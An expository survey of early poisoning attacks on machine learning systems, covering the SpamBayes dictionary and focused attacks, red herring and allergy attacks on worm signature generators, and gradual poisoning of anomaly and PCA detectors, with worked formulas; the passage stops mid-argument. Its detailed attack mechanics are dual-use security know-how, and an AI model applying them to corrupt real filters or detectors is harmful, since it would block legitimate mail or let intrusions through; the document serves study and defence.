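# Early poisoning attacks on spam filters and support vector machines, 2008 to 2012

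## What is a poisoning attack on a learning system?

In a poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters examples in a machine learning system's training data so that the trained system makes errors the attacker wants. Spam filters were an early target because they learn from mail, which anyone can send. In 2008 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used specially written spam to make SpamBayes, a popular statistical spam filter, block legitimate messages. By 2012 the research had moved on to support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes of examples with the widest possible margin. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) gave a method for computing a damaging training example using calculus. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST),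 date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms.

### A filter that learns from the mail it receives

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) assume that an organisation runs one SpamBayes filter for all its staff. The organisation trains the filter on everyone's received mail and retrains it periodically, for example every week, because both spam and ordinary correspondence change over time.

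A spam filter learns from a training set of messages, each labelled as spam or ham (legitimate mail). A learning algorithm uses these messages to produce a classifier, a rule for labelling new messages. The classifier works on features, which are measurable properties of a message. In a spam filter, most features are tokens, meaning words or other strings in the header and body, and their order usually does not matter. SpamBayes scores each token by how often it has appeared in spam and in ham, then combines the scores to classify the whole message.

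A false positive is a ham message that the filter classifies as spam, and a false negative is a spam message that it classifies as ham. Most filters have a threshold that trades one error against the other, so a stricter setting blocks more spam but also more legitimate mail. SpamBayes has a third verdict, unsure, for messages it cannot confidently classify as either. Some mail programs move unsure messages to a separate folder and others leave them in the inbox, and Nelson and colleagues regard a large number of them as almost as troublesome as errors. A filter that marked every message unsure would save its users no time.

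An attacker gets messages into the training set of such a filter mostly by sending mail. If the organisation trains on everything it receives, it trains on the attacker's messages too. If someone labels the training messages by hand, the attacker's messages still go in, correctly labelled as spam. If the organisation trains only on the filter's mistakes, the attacker has to write messages that the current filter gets wrong, which Nelson and colleagues think may be possible. They call the general premise, that the attacker can send mail which the victim will use for training, the contamination assumption.

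Users can also supply wrong labels. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, trained their filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label. They set the false positive rate at 10% for their comparisons and attributed part of this seemingly high rate to labelling error, since users may mislabel mail by accident or out of malice, or may disagree about what spam is.

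### Why learning depends on the future resembling the past

The learning algorithm can only count errors on mail it already has. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write the usual procedure as a minimisation:

f* = argmin over f in Ω of Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

The sum runs over the training set, where x is a message's features and y is its label. The loss ℓ measures how badly the classifier f does on that message. The term ρ(f) penalises complicated classifiers, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and Ω is the set of classifiers the algorithm can choose from. The classifier with the lowest total is f*.

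Users care about next week's mail, which does not appear in the formula. Low error on old mail is a good guide to low error on new mail if both come from the same distribution, meaning roughly the same kinds of message in the same proportions. Barreno and colleagues call the assumption that they do the stationarity assumption. Real mail violates it because spam changes over time. An attacker can violate it on purpose by changing the messages that the filter learns from or the messages that it later has to sort.

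Retraining is the standard way to handle ordinary drift, but it also gives the attacker a new opportunity every week. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) pointed out that continual training may make it easier to attack the training data, and that a gradual attack may be hard to detect.

### Three ways to sort the attacks

The 2006 paper, which used a network intrusion detector as its running example, also contained the first version of a classification that much of the later literature adopted. The full version, in the 2010 paper by Marco Barreno, Blaine Nelson, Anthony Joseph and J. D. Tygar, sorts attacks along three independent axes.

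The axis of influence separates causative attacks, which change the training data, from exploratory attacks, which do not. Causative attack is the Berkeley group's name for what most people now call a poisoning attack. Exploratory attacks include evasion, where the attacker disguises an input so that the trained classifier gets it wrong, and probing, where the attacker sends test inputs to learn how the classifier behaves. Barreno and colleagues describe the difference as a game in which the defender first chooses a learning algorithm. In the exploratory game, the attacker then chooses only how to generate the data on which the trained classifier will run. In the causative game, the attacker also chooses how to shape the training data, and so influences the classifier itself. Both sides are scored by how serious the classifier's errors on the new data are.

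The security violation axis separates integrity attacks, which aim for false negatives so that harmful inputs get through, from availability attacks, which aim for false positives so that users are denied legitimate inputs. In the 2006 version, an availability attack meant causing so many errors of both kinds that the system became unusable. In the 2010 version, it meant denial of service, usually through false positives, which is the definition that fits the spam filter experiments.

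The remaining axis, specificity, ranges from targeted attacks on one particular input to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class of inputs. The last two axes give four kinds of poisoning attack, each with an example in spam filtering.

In a targeted integrity attack, a spammer manipulates the filter's training so that it will let a particular message through later. Barreno and colleagues give the example of a sales pitch, "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", and a harmless message sent before it, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both contain the same words, so a filter that records only which words occur cannot tell them apart. Once the filter has learned that the harmless message is ham, the pitch looks like ham too. The filter must retrain before the spam campaign starts, and the attack would be harder if the pitch contained a word like "Viagra", which has a long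 record in spam.

An indiscriminate integrity attack aims to get any spam through, rather than a particular message. Barreno and colleagues give the example of a spammer who has many variants of one message and does not mind which one gets through. Graham-Cumming devised and tested a different version, described in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). Some filters estimate how typical a word is of spam by the share of spam messages that contain it. If 500 of 1,000 spam messages contain a word, the estimate is 50%. Adding 9,000 spam messages that each consist of one random string lowers it to 5%. Graham-Cumming sent such one-word messages to a filter that automatically trained on its own classifications. The share of real spam it caught fell from 99.80% to about 97%, but getting 101 of 3,417 spam messages delivered took 341,700 additional messages, and he called the attack impractical.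 Still, the test shows that training on correctly labelled spam can make a filter let more spam through.

In an indiscriminate availability attack, the attacker tries to make the filter useless. In the dictionary attack of Nelson and colleagues, the attacker sends spam containing a whole vocabulary. After training on these messages, the filter treats ordinary words as signs of spam and begins to block ordinary mail. Users who lose enough legitimate messages will switch the filter off or search their spam folders, and in both cases they see the spammer's advertisements.

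A targeted availability attack is harder to notice. In the "focused attack" that Nelson and colleagues describe, a contractor wants to keep a competitor's bid from reaching a customer. The contractor sends the customer spam containing the names of the competing company, its products and its employees, so the filter learns to associate those names with spam before the bid arrives. The rest of the customer's mail may be filtered as usual.

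Current standards do not use quite the same categories as the older papers. Vassilev and colleagues keep availability and integrity as attackers' goals and add privacy, but they classify targeted poisoning as an integrity attack because it makes the system give the particular wrong answer the attacker wants. They would therefore classify the blocked bid as an integrity violation.

### Poisoning and evasion

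The best-known evasion attacks on spam filters are good word attacks, which leave the filter itself unchanged. The spammer takes a message that the filter blocks and adds words that the filter associates with legitimate mail, until they outweigh the words it associates with spam.

Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tried this with one very short spam message. They trained SpamBayes on 3,000 spam and 3,000 ham messages, then made 1,000 variants of the short message at each of several lengths by adding randomly chosen common English words. SpamBayes classified 984 of the 1,000 variants with 50 added words as unsure, and 943 of the 1,000 with 100 added words as ham. A second filter, CRM114, caught every variant. The SpamBayes result calls for some caution because it rests on a single source message and because, according to a criticism Graham-Cumming reports, the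 test mail had very little header information, which most such filters rely on heavily.

Lowd and Meek worked on a larger scale, with two types of filter. Naive Bayes treats words as independent pieces of evidence, and maximum entropy fits the weights of all words together. They measured how many added words it took to get half of the currently blocked spam through:

| How the spammer finds the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
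|---|---|---|
| Guessing from public text, no access to the filter | 112 words | 149 words |
| Testing words on the filter, best list found | 29 words, 61,982 test messages | 9 words, 68,987 test messages |

The guesses that worked best were words frequent in ordinary English and rare in spam. Words picked at random from a dictionary made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried them. (Lowd and Meek call that failed tactic a dictionary attack. It is evasion, and only the name links it to the poisoning attack of 2008.)

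Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. Before retraining, their best word lists made the naive Bayes filter block 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter nearly 100% less. After they retrained the filters on messages that included the disguised spam, the loss almost disappeared, because words that spammers overuse soon stop being signs of legitimate mail.

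But those words also occur in legitimate mail. A spam message full of common words is an evasion attempt when it arrives. If the organisation then labels it as spam and trains on it, it also poisons the filter by counting against every legitimate message that shares its words. Lowd and Meek's retraining results cover blocked spam but not this effect on legitimate mail. Wittel and Wu had earlier proposed studying how retraining on such messages would affect the false positive rate.

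Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 technical report in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The filter's precision, the percentage of messages classified as spam that really are spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. NIST's taxonomy dates the first poisoning attack on spam classification to 2008, which leaves out this experiment. This may be partly because people working on spam filters at the time used "Bayesian poisoning" both for words that disguised a spam message and for words that corrupted the filter's training.

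### What the attacker knows and controls

A claim that an attack works means little without a description of the attacker, starting with what the attacker knows. Paul Graham, whose essays popularised Bayesian filtering, argued in 2002 that the words that best mark a person's mail as legitimate are the names of friends and terms from their work, and that spammers have no way of finding these out. His argument is reasonable for a bulk mailer but weak for a business rival. Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and often something about the training data. They prefer to overestimate the attacker, as is customary in computer security. Researchers now call an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box if the attacker has little or none, and gray-box for anything in between.

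The share of training examples that come from the attacker, called the contamination rate, matters just as much. In Graham-Cumming's largest test, one-word messages made up about 97% of the mail passing through the filter, which is why nobody worried about his attack. An attacker who controlled all the training data could prevent nearly any learning, so the interesting question is how small a share is enough for an attack to succeed. The rate counts messages regardless of their length, even though a single message can contain an entire dictionary.

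Poisoning attacks also depend on who assigns the labels. Nelson and colleagues let their attacker write any message body but not the headers, and they assume that the victim always trains on the attack messages as spam. The labels in their experiments are therefore correct. If attack messages were labelled as ham, the attacker would have more options, including ways to get spam into the inbox. Barreno and colleagues expect that control over labels would help little if the attacker only wants to block legitimate mail.

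## What did theory and attacks on simpler detectors show?

Long before anyone poisoned SpamBayes, learning theorists had asked how much bad training data a learner can tolerate. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), Kearns and Li proved that if an adversary controls a fraction β of the examples, no learner can guarantee an error below ε once β reaches ε/(1 + ε). This theorem limits even the best possible learner. To find out how badly a particular learner fails, researchers had to attack actual systems, as they did with spam filters, worm detectors and anomaly detectors between 2004 and 2010.

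### A limit for every learner

In Kearns and Li's model, a learner requests examples of two classes, which for a mail filter would be spam and ham. Each example is chosen by an adversary with probability β and is otherwise genuine. The adversary knows the correct rule, the distribution of genuine examples and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. The learner succeeds if, for every possible distribution of examples, it produces with high probability a classifier whose false positive and false negative rates on genuine examples are both below ε.

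The proof constructs two situations that need different classifiers but produce identical training data. Kearns and Li use four abstract points, but four kinds of mail can illustrate the idea. Suppose a London office counts newsletters as spam and invoices as ham, and a Paris office does the reverse. Both count adverts as spam and personal letters as ham. London's genuine spam consists of 950 adverts and 50 newsletters, and the adversary adds 50 invoices labelled as spam. Paris's genuine spam consists of 950 adverts and 50 invoices, and the adversary adds 50 newsletters labelled as spam. The spam in both training sets is then 950 adverts, 50 newsletters and 50 invoices. The adversary makes the ham match in the same way, by adding newsletters labelled as ham in London and invoices labelled as ham in Paris.

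No algorithm can tell the two offices apart, so any classifier it produces will misclassify newsletters in one of them, either 5% of London's spam or 5% of Paris's ham. The adversary supplied 50 of every 1,050 messages, or 4.8%, which is ε/(1 + ε) when ε is 5%.

Collecting more mail does not help, because the proportions stay the same. Learning is possible below the limit but takes many more examples close to it. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, when β is Δ below the limit, a learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, so halving Δ at least doubles the number needed. Here d measures how varied the available classifiers are.

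An attacker who contaminates a fraction β of the training data can force an error rate of β/(1 − β). Contamination of 1% therefore forces an error of only about 1%, and an organisation that wants a guaranteed error below 5% must keep contamination below about 4.8%.

That figure is a minimum, and a real filter can do much worse. Kearns and Li also prove an upper bound: a classifier that nearly minimises its disagreements with a large enough training set has an error below ε, provided that β is below ε/4. At 1% contamination, its error is therefore at most slightly above 4%. But finding such a classifier may take impractically long, and SpamBayes does not search for one. In the 2008 experiments, it lost far more than 4% of ham at the same contamination rate.

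The theorem also assumes an adversary who can choose labels, and every message that the adversary plants in the two offices has the wrong label. Random mistakes can be much less harmful than malicious ones. Kearns and Li cite a result by Angluin and Laird that some kinds of rule remain learnable when random mistakes affect nearly half the labels. A spammer usually has less freedom than the theorem's adversary, because the victim will label the spam correctly. The theorem does not establish how much harm correctly labelled examples can do.

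### The argument over "Bayesian poisoning"

Early experiments with spam filters did not settle that question. At a 2004 MIT conference, Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on POPFile, a Bayesian mail filter. In one, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the variants got through. In the other, he included a remote image that notified the sender when a message reached the recipient, and he used this feedback to train a second filter on the words that had worked. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get spam delivered.

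Both were evasion attacks, because neither relied on the recipient's filter learning from the messages. The successful one was also easy to stop, since a mail program that does not load remote images gives the spammer no feedback.

An experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd in the same year came closer to poisoning because it changed the training mail. In the test with the larger drop in precision, the share of legitimate messages among those classified as spam roughly doubled, from 16% to 33%. The filter now classified messages as spam too readily, which is the effect that the dictionary attack later exploited.

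They added the words to the test spam as well as the training spam, so the results do not isolate the effect of training. Precision depends on how much spam and ham the test set contains, so the drop in precision does not measure the share of legitimate mail the filter would block.

Stern, Mason and Shepherd suggested ignoring common words when classifying mail, or moving scores closer to a neutral 0.5 for words that an attacker could easily guess. Either change would make the filter rely more on words particular to the user.

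### Poisoning worm detectors

Research on computer worms, programs that spread by breaking into one machine after another, gave clearer evidence that correctly labelled examples can do serious harm. A network filter can stop a worm if the filter has a signature, a pattern of bytes that identifies the worm's traffic. Some worms scramble most of their code in each copy, but every copy must still contain the few byte strings that trigger the flaw in the victim's software. Polygraph, a system that James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song published in 2005, looks for those strings by comparing suspected worm traffic with ordinary traffic.

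A year later, Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) attacked their own system, Polygraph, in *Paragraph*. Polygraph's simplest learner builds a signature from the strings that occur in every worm sample, and the filter blocks traffic that contains all of them. In their "red herring" attack, the worm's author adds strings the worm does not need.

Suppose every copy of the worm starts with 400 useless strings, so that all 400 end up in the signature. The attacker then leaves one string out, and the signature no longer matches. When the learner catches a new copy and corrects the signature, the attacker leaves out another string. The filter misses every new copy until the learner has collected 400 samples. This version, the dropped red herring attack, requires the worm to detect when a new signature has appeared.

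A randomised version avoids that problem. Each copy includes each of α useless strings with probability p. After s samples, about αpˢ useless strings have appeared in every sample by chance and entered the signature. A new copy contains all of these with probability p^(αpˢ), so the signature misses a fraction 1 − p^(αpˢ) of new copies. With 400 strings and p = 0.995, it still misses about 70% of new copies after 100 samples.

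The team checked the formula with a real exploit against the ATPhttpd web server. The exploit already needed 800 bytes of padding, which they replaced with 400 two-byte strings. The miss rates they measured on 1,000 new copies agreed with the predictions.

They then calculated how far a worm would spread among one million vulnerable machines if the learner monitored 1,000 internet addresses:

| Worm | Machines infected |
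|---|---|
| Scrambled code, no red herrings | 4,990 |
| Randomised red herrings, p = 0.999 | 305,000 |
| Dropped red herrings | 330,000 |

These figures come from a model that favours the defender, since it assumes that the learner recognises every worm sample correctly and that updated signatures reach the whole network instantly. However, the results also depend on the learner. Hamsa, a competing system, stops adding strings to a signature once the signature causes few enough false positives. Hamsa missed 5% of worm copies under the randomised attack that made Polygraph miss 70%.

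Polygraph also has a naive Bayes learner, which works much like a Bayesian spam filter. It scores each string by how much more often the string occurs in worm samples than in ordinary traffic, then multiplies the scores of the strings it finds. Red herrings do not defeat this learner because it sets its threshold based on the false positive rate on ordinary traffic. Newsome and colleagues defeated it with a correlated outlier attack, which uses strings that appear together in a small part of ordinary traffic.

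This works because their formula multiplies the scores of the strings in a request. Suppose an uncommon but legitimate type of request contains ten such strings, each of which occurs in 5% of ordinary requests. The attacker puts three of the ten, chosen at random, into each copy of the worm. Each string then occurs in 30% of worm samples and gets a score of 30/5 = 6. The three strings in a worm copy contribute 6³, or 216, while the ten in a legitimate request contribute 6¹⁰, about 60 million. The worm's score is also multiplied by the scores of the strings it needs to break in, but the legitimate request still scores higher unless those strings occur in fewer than about one in 280,000 ordinary requests.

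Any threshold low enough to catch the worm will therefore also block these legitimate requests. More samples do not fix this, because the mistake comes from multiplying the scores as if the strings were independent. Newsome and colleagues suggested, without testing it on mail, that the attack would also work on spam filters. A spammer could use words that tend to occur together in job offers, and a user who trained the filter on that spam might lose a real offer. Nelson and colleagues tried a similar attack, the focused attack, two years later.

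### Making a worm detector block web pages

An attacker can also turn a signature generator against legitimate traffic without writing a worm. Chung and Mok demonstrated this on Autograph in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (2006). Autograph is an older system that collects traffic from machines that appear to be scanning the network for victims, divides it into blocks of bytes, and turns the most common blocks into signatures.

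Chung and Mok made two of their own machines look like scanners by sending connection requests with a combination of settings that normal traffic never uses. The machines then connected to the network properly and sent fragments of an ordinary web page request, repeating each fragment many times. Autograph produced signatures that matched the request, and a firewall using them would have blocked people from visiting the page.

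Chung and Mok tried this attack with three pages on the University of Texas website, using fragments of 40 to 160 bytes and several Autograph configurations. Whenever the fragments were at least as long as Autograph's minimum block, at least 8 of 10 rounds produced one or more signatures. They had put every block from the complete requests on a list of blocks that Autograph must not use, but a fragment that starts in the middle of a request divides into different blocks, which are not on the list.

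The experiment was easier than a real attack in one respect, because Chung and Mok ran Autograph on recordings of their own traffic, with none from real worms or scanners mixed in. They expected an attacker could overcome this difference with perhaps twenty machines and more repetition. The signatures also applied mainly to requests from Internet Explorer, the browser whose requests they had imitated.

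An obvious defence is to test each new signature on normal traffic before using it. Chung and Mok pointed out that an attacker can evade this test by targeting traffic that does not exist yet. Many news sites put the date in their web addresses, so a signature containing next week's date matches nothing today and passes the test. In a follow-up paper, Chung and Mok (2007) described two more attacks that such tests cannot stop if normal traffic has certain common characteristics.

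Unlike the red herring attacks, the allergy attack depends on Autograph mislabeling harmless requests as worm traffic. Chung and Mok blamed the way such systems extract common bytes without checking what those bytes do. Newsome and colleagues reached a similar conclusion and recommended running the vulnerable program under observation to find which parts of an input cause the break-in.

### How an attacker moves an average

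An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like, without needing labelled attacks, and raises an alarm when something is too different. Detectors of this kind allowed the most exact analysis of poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* describes earlier poisoning research as limited to such simple detectors, which leaves out the work on worms and spam.

The simplest model of normal data is an average. If n values have the mean m and an attacker adds a value x, the new mean is

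(nm + x)/(n + 1) = m + (x − m)/(n + 1)

Adding a single value of 1,010 to 99 values with a mean of 10 raises the mean to 20. An attacker can move the mean as far as they like by choosing a more extreme value.

A detector can prevent this by learning only from inputs it accepts as normal. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, studied a detector that represents inputs as points and accepts those within a distance r of the mean of the training points. An attacker who wants the detector to accept a particular exploit cannot plant points far outside this region, but can plant one on its edge, in the direction of the exploit. The mean moves slightly, the region moves with it, and the attacker plants the next point on the new edge.

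The speed of this attack depends on whether the detector discards old data. If it keeps everything, each planted point moves the mean less than the one before. Starting from n genuine points, i planted points move the mean by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. For this case, Nelson and Joseph found in 2006 that the number of points the attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance the mean must move, and Kloft and Laskov give a new proof.

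But a detector that never forgets adapts poorly when normal traffic changes. Kloft and Laskov therefore analysed a detector with a fixed number of training points, n, which makes room for each new point by removing the equivalent of one average point. Here i planted points move the mean by i/n radii. The difference is large over longer distances:

| Distance to move the mean | Points needed if the detector keeps everything | Points needed if it keeps only n |
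|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | at least 1.7n | n |
| 2 radii | at least 6.4n | 2n |
| 5 radii | at least 147n | 5n |

In simulations, the attacker made steady progress even when the detector replaced the old point nearest to the new one, which preserves more of the variety in the training data. With many features, this method was almost as easy to attack as removing an average point. Kloft and Laskov also tested it on 2,950 normal requests to a web server at the Fraunhofer FIRST institute, with exploits from 20 classes. The attacker had to replace at most 35% of the original training points before the detector accepted the exploit.

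These results assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. If genuine traffic keeps arriving too, it pulls the mean back. Let β be the attacker's share of new points and D the distance the mean has moved so far, in radii. For the detector that removes an average point, planted points push the mean outwards by β/n per step on average, while genuine points pull it back by (1 − β)D/n. The two forces balance when

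D = β/(1 − β)

On average, the attacker can't get further than this, however long the attack continues. At a contamination rate of 5%, the limit is about 0.053 radii. The same expression gives the minimum error in Kearns and Li's theorem, because both results depend on the ratio of planted to genuine examples, but here it gives a distance.

The prediction closely matched the results of a simulation. To make the detector accept one exploit against Microsoft's web server, the attacker had to move the mean by about 0.18 radii. According to the formula, this required 15.2% of the traffic. In simulation, the attack worked at 16% and failed at 14%. Across all 20 classes of exploit, the required share was between about 5% and 15%.

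An attacker would have to send a lot of traffic to reach that share on a busy website, but much less on a quiet one. The exploits all lay within 0.18 radii of the region that the detector already accepted, and the required shares would be higher for exploits that were easier to distinguish from normal requests. The guarantee also assumes that genuine traffic stays centred on the same point, which is not true of a network whose normal use is changing.

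Kloft and Laskov's longer paper, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012), puts so much weight on proofs because, it argues, experiments cannot establish that a system is secure. Security concerns what an attacker could do and not only what happens on average. The paper also adds a limit on the detector's false positive rate. This restricts the attacker because moving the accepted region towards an exploit moves it away from some normal traffic, and the resulting false alarms can reveal the attack.

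### Gradual poisoning of a network detector

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) attacked a more complicated detector, designed for the backbone networks that carry internet traffic over long distances. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of measurements varies most. The detector treats variation in those directions as normal and raises an alarm when too much of the traffic falls outside them.

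An attacker who plans to flood part of the network can first send extra traffic, called chaff, along the same route while the detector is collecting training data. The chaff increases the variance in that direction. With enough chaff, the detector treats the direction as part of the normal pattern and may miss the flood. Variance depends on the square of the distance from the mean, so a few large bursts can increase it considerably.

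If the detector retrains regularly, the attacker can also start with very little chaff and increase the amount with each retraining. The detector has already trained on the earlier chaff, so the larger amount does not look unusual. Kloft and Laskov's attacker uses the same principle when placing each point at the edge of the accepted region.

Rubinstein and colleagues developed a defence, ANTIDOTE, that replaces ordinary PCA with a version based on robust statistics, which give less weight to extreme values. The median is a simple example of a robust statistic. In the earlier example, the value of 1,010 doubled the mean of 99 values, but it could move their median at most halfway to the next value. Rubinstein and colleagues found that poisoning distorted the ordinary detector much more than the robust one. Robust statistics still work only if most of the data is genuine, because an attacker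 who supplies more than half of the values can move a median anywhere.

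## How can spam teach SpamBayes to block legitimate mail?

An attacker who sends only 1% of a filter's training messages can still supply most of the evidence about an individual word. SpamBayes scores each word separately, using counts of the training messages that contain it. If a word has appeared in five messages and the attacker sends another 101 that contain it, the attacker has written 95% of the messages used to score that word. Both attacks that Nelson and colleagues designed in 2008 exploit this word-by-word scoring.

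### What the attacker is allowed to do

Under the contamination assumption, the attacker can send mail that the victim will train on. The attacker does not control the headers or the label, which is always spam.

A careful user might try to remove the attack messages before training. In *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Barreno (2008) doubts this would work, because only a very sophisticated user could tell whether a spam message would damage the filter. He also expects attackers could evade simple checks on a message's length or wording.

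The restriction on headers helps the victim, because a legitimate message has some header tokens that the attacker could not corrupt. In the experiments, the dictionary attack messages had empty headers, and the focused attack messages had the complete headers of randomly chosen real spam messages.

The attack assumes that its messages will be labelled as spam for training, but they may not be. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, notes that many users train on the filter's own verdicts and correct only the mistakes and the unsure messages. A message containing a whole dictionary includes the victim's best ham words as well as the best spam words, so the filter may not recognise it as spam. If nobody corrects the label, the filter trains on the message as ham and scores its words as more legitimate. The attack therefore relies on a user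 who corrects the filter's mistakes, or on a rule that labels the message correctly.

An attacker whose mail the victim does train on as ham can try to get spam into the inbox instead of blocking legitimate mail. *Misleading Learners* (2009), a later version of the 2008 paper, adds an attack that does this. Nelson compares it to a focused attack by someone who knows every word of the target message, which is reasonable because the attacker will write the target message too.

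### From counts to word scores

SpamBayes uses a scoring method by Gary Robinson, who built on Paul Graham's ideas about Bayesian filtering. Suppose the training set contains S spam and H ham messages, and a word occurs in s of the spam and h of the ham. The raw score of the word is

P = (s/S) / (s/S + h/H)

The formula for a word's raw score compares the share of spam that contains the word with the share of ham that contains it. The score is 1 for a word found only in spam, 0 for a word found only in ham, and 0.5 for a word equally common in both. Because the formula uses shares, it treats spam and ham as equally likely in advance, even if the user receives far more of one than the other.

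Raw scores are unreliable for rare words. If a word has occurred once, in a spam message, its raw score is 1, although the single occurrence may have been a coincidence. Robinson's method therefore pulls each score towards a neutral value:

f = (c·x + n·P) / (c + n)

Here n is the number of training messages that contain the word, x is the neutral value, and c sets how strongly the score is pulled toward x. Nelson gives defaults of 0.5 for x and 1 for c. With these settings, the filter treats each word as if it had already seen one extra message with a score of 0.5. The word that occurred once in spam gets 0.75 instead of 1, while a word that occurred in a thousand messages keeps almost exactly its raw score.

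Nelson points out that this smoothing also closes a security hole. SpamBayes multiplies word scores together when it classifies a message. Without smoothing, every word found only in ham would have a score of 0, and one such word would make the whole product 0. A spammer could then keep a message from being labeled spam by including just one of these words.

### From word scores to a verdict

To classify a message, SpamBayes looks up the score of each word in it. It ignores words with scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and if more than 150 words remain, it uses the 150 whose scores are furthest from 0.5. Repeating a word within the message has no effect.

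A word that is new to the filter scores exactly 0.5, so the filter ignores it. In *Back to language issue (long)*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, Peters (2003) explained that almost all test reports had favoured ignoring words with scores near 0.5. He added that counting every word would create a weakness that spammers could exploit. With the default settings, gibberish had no effect on a message's score.

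SpamBayes then combines the n remaining scores with a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for combining independent significance tests. It multiplies the scores to get a product Q and calculates the probability that n random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a smaller product. Nelson and colleagues write this probability using the chi-square distribution, but it also has a simple form:

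A = Q × (1 + L + L²/2! + … + Lⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!), where L = −ln Q

A is close to 1 if the word scores are high and close to 0 if several of them are very low. SpamBayes repeats the calculation with 1 − f in place of each score f. This gives another probability, B, which is close to 1 if the message looks like ham. The message score is

I = (1 + A − B) / 2

A message with strong evidence on both sides has low values of both A and B, so its score is near 0.5. By default, SpamBayes classifies a message as ham if its score is at most 0.15, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as unsure in between, but users can change both thresholds. These defaults are from the 2008 paper; Baxter (2003), in another message to the mailing list, *changing various Options settings*, gives 0.20 as the lower threshold.

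### What 101 attack messages do

Suppose the victim's training set contains 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and the attacker adds 101 messages that each contain every word, for a contamination rate of 1%. The victim correctly labels the new messages as spam and retrains the filter, which uses a neutral value of 0.5 and a strength of 1.

For example, a word that has appeared in 5 ham messages and no spam before the attack has a raw score of 0, which smoothing raises to 0.5/6, or about 0.08. After the attack, the word appears in 101 of 5,101 spam messages, or 1.98%, and still in only 0.1% of ham. Its raw score rises to 1.98/2.08, or 0.952, and its smoothed score to about 0.95, so the word is now good evidence of spam instead of ham.

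A common word moves much less. If a word has appeared in 1,000 ham and 50 spam messages, the attack raises the share of spam containing it from 1% to about 3%, but 20% of ham contains it too. The score rises only from 0.05 to 0.13. The table adds two other cases:

| Messages containing the word before the attack | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 (ignored) | over 0.99 |
| 5 ham, no spam | 0.08 | 0.95 |
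| 50 ham, no spam | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 ham, 50 spam | 0.05 | 0.13 |

The attack messages make up about 2% of the spam, so each word in them now occurs in at least 2% of spam. Any of these words that occurs in less than 2% of ham therefore has a raw score above 0.5. For the rarest words, the attacker needs fewer than 101 messages. Eight are enough to raise the score of the word with 5 occurrences in ham above 0.6, where SpamBayes starts to count it as evidence of spam.

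Words that the filter had never seen before training end up with the highest spam scores. The rule that protected the filter from gibberish no longer applies to them, because they are no longer unknown. If a colleague later uses one of these words for the first time, it will be among the strongest evidence of spam in the message.

The effect on a whole message depends on its mix of words. For example, a legitimate message in which only two words count, the rare word with 5 occurrences and the common one with 1,050, scores 0.02 before the attack. Afterwards the words score 0.948 and 0.129, and their product is 0.122, so A is 0.38. The values of 1 − f are 0.052 and 0.871, so B is 0.19. The message score is then (1 + 0.38 − 0.19)/2, or 0.60, which changes the verdict from ham to unsure.

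The same calculation for messages with five words that count, each with the record of either the rare or the common word, gives these results:

| Rare words | Common words | Message score after the attack | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.01 | ham |
| 1 | 4 | 0.18 | unsure |
| 2 | 3 | 0.50 | unsure |
| 3 | 2 | 0.76 | unsure |
| 4 | 1 | 0.96 | spam |
| 5 | 0 | over 0.99 | spam |

Before the attack, all six messages score below 0.003. The formula implies that rare words account for most of the increase in a message's score, while common words mostly keep it from being blocked. The limit of 150 words strengthens this effect in long messages because, after the attack, the rare word's score is further from 0.5 than the common word's, so the filter selects the rare word first.

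Nelson attributes the weakness to SpamBayes scoring each word independently and classifying a message using only words that occur in it. A rare word's score therefore depends on very few messages, which makes it easy to change. Real messages contain header tokens and many more words than these examples, so the tables illustrate the mechanism but do not predict an error rate.

### Why adding words should help the attacker

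Nelson and colleagues also asked what the best possible attack message would contain. They describe the attacker's knowledge as a list of probabilities, p, which gives each word's chance of appearing in the victim's next legitimate message, m. The attacker chooses the words of an attack message, a, to make the expected score of m as high as possible:

maximise E[I_a(m)] over a, with m drawn from p

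I_a(m) is the score that SpamBayes gives message m after training on attack message a. Adding a word to the attack does not change the score of any other word, and a message's score never falls when the score of a word in it rises. If both observations are true, adding a word cannot weaken the attack, so the best attack message contains every possible word.

The argument also assumes that including a word in the attack raises that word's own score, a premise the 2008 paper does not list separately. Nelson examined all three premises in an appendix to his dissertation, and two of them have exceptions.

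The premise that words do not affect each other holds when the number of attack messages is fixed. Including "invoice" in the attack changes only the count for "invoice". But each attack message also adds one to the total number of spam messages, S. A word missing from the attack then appears in the same number of spam messages out of a larger total, so its raw score falls.

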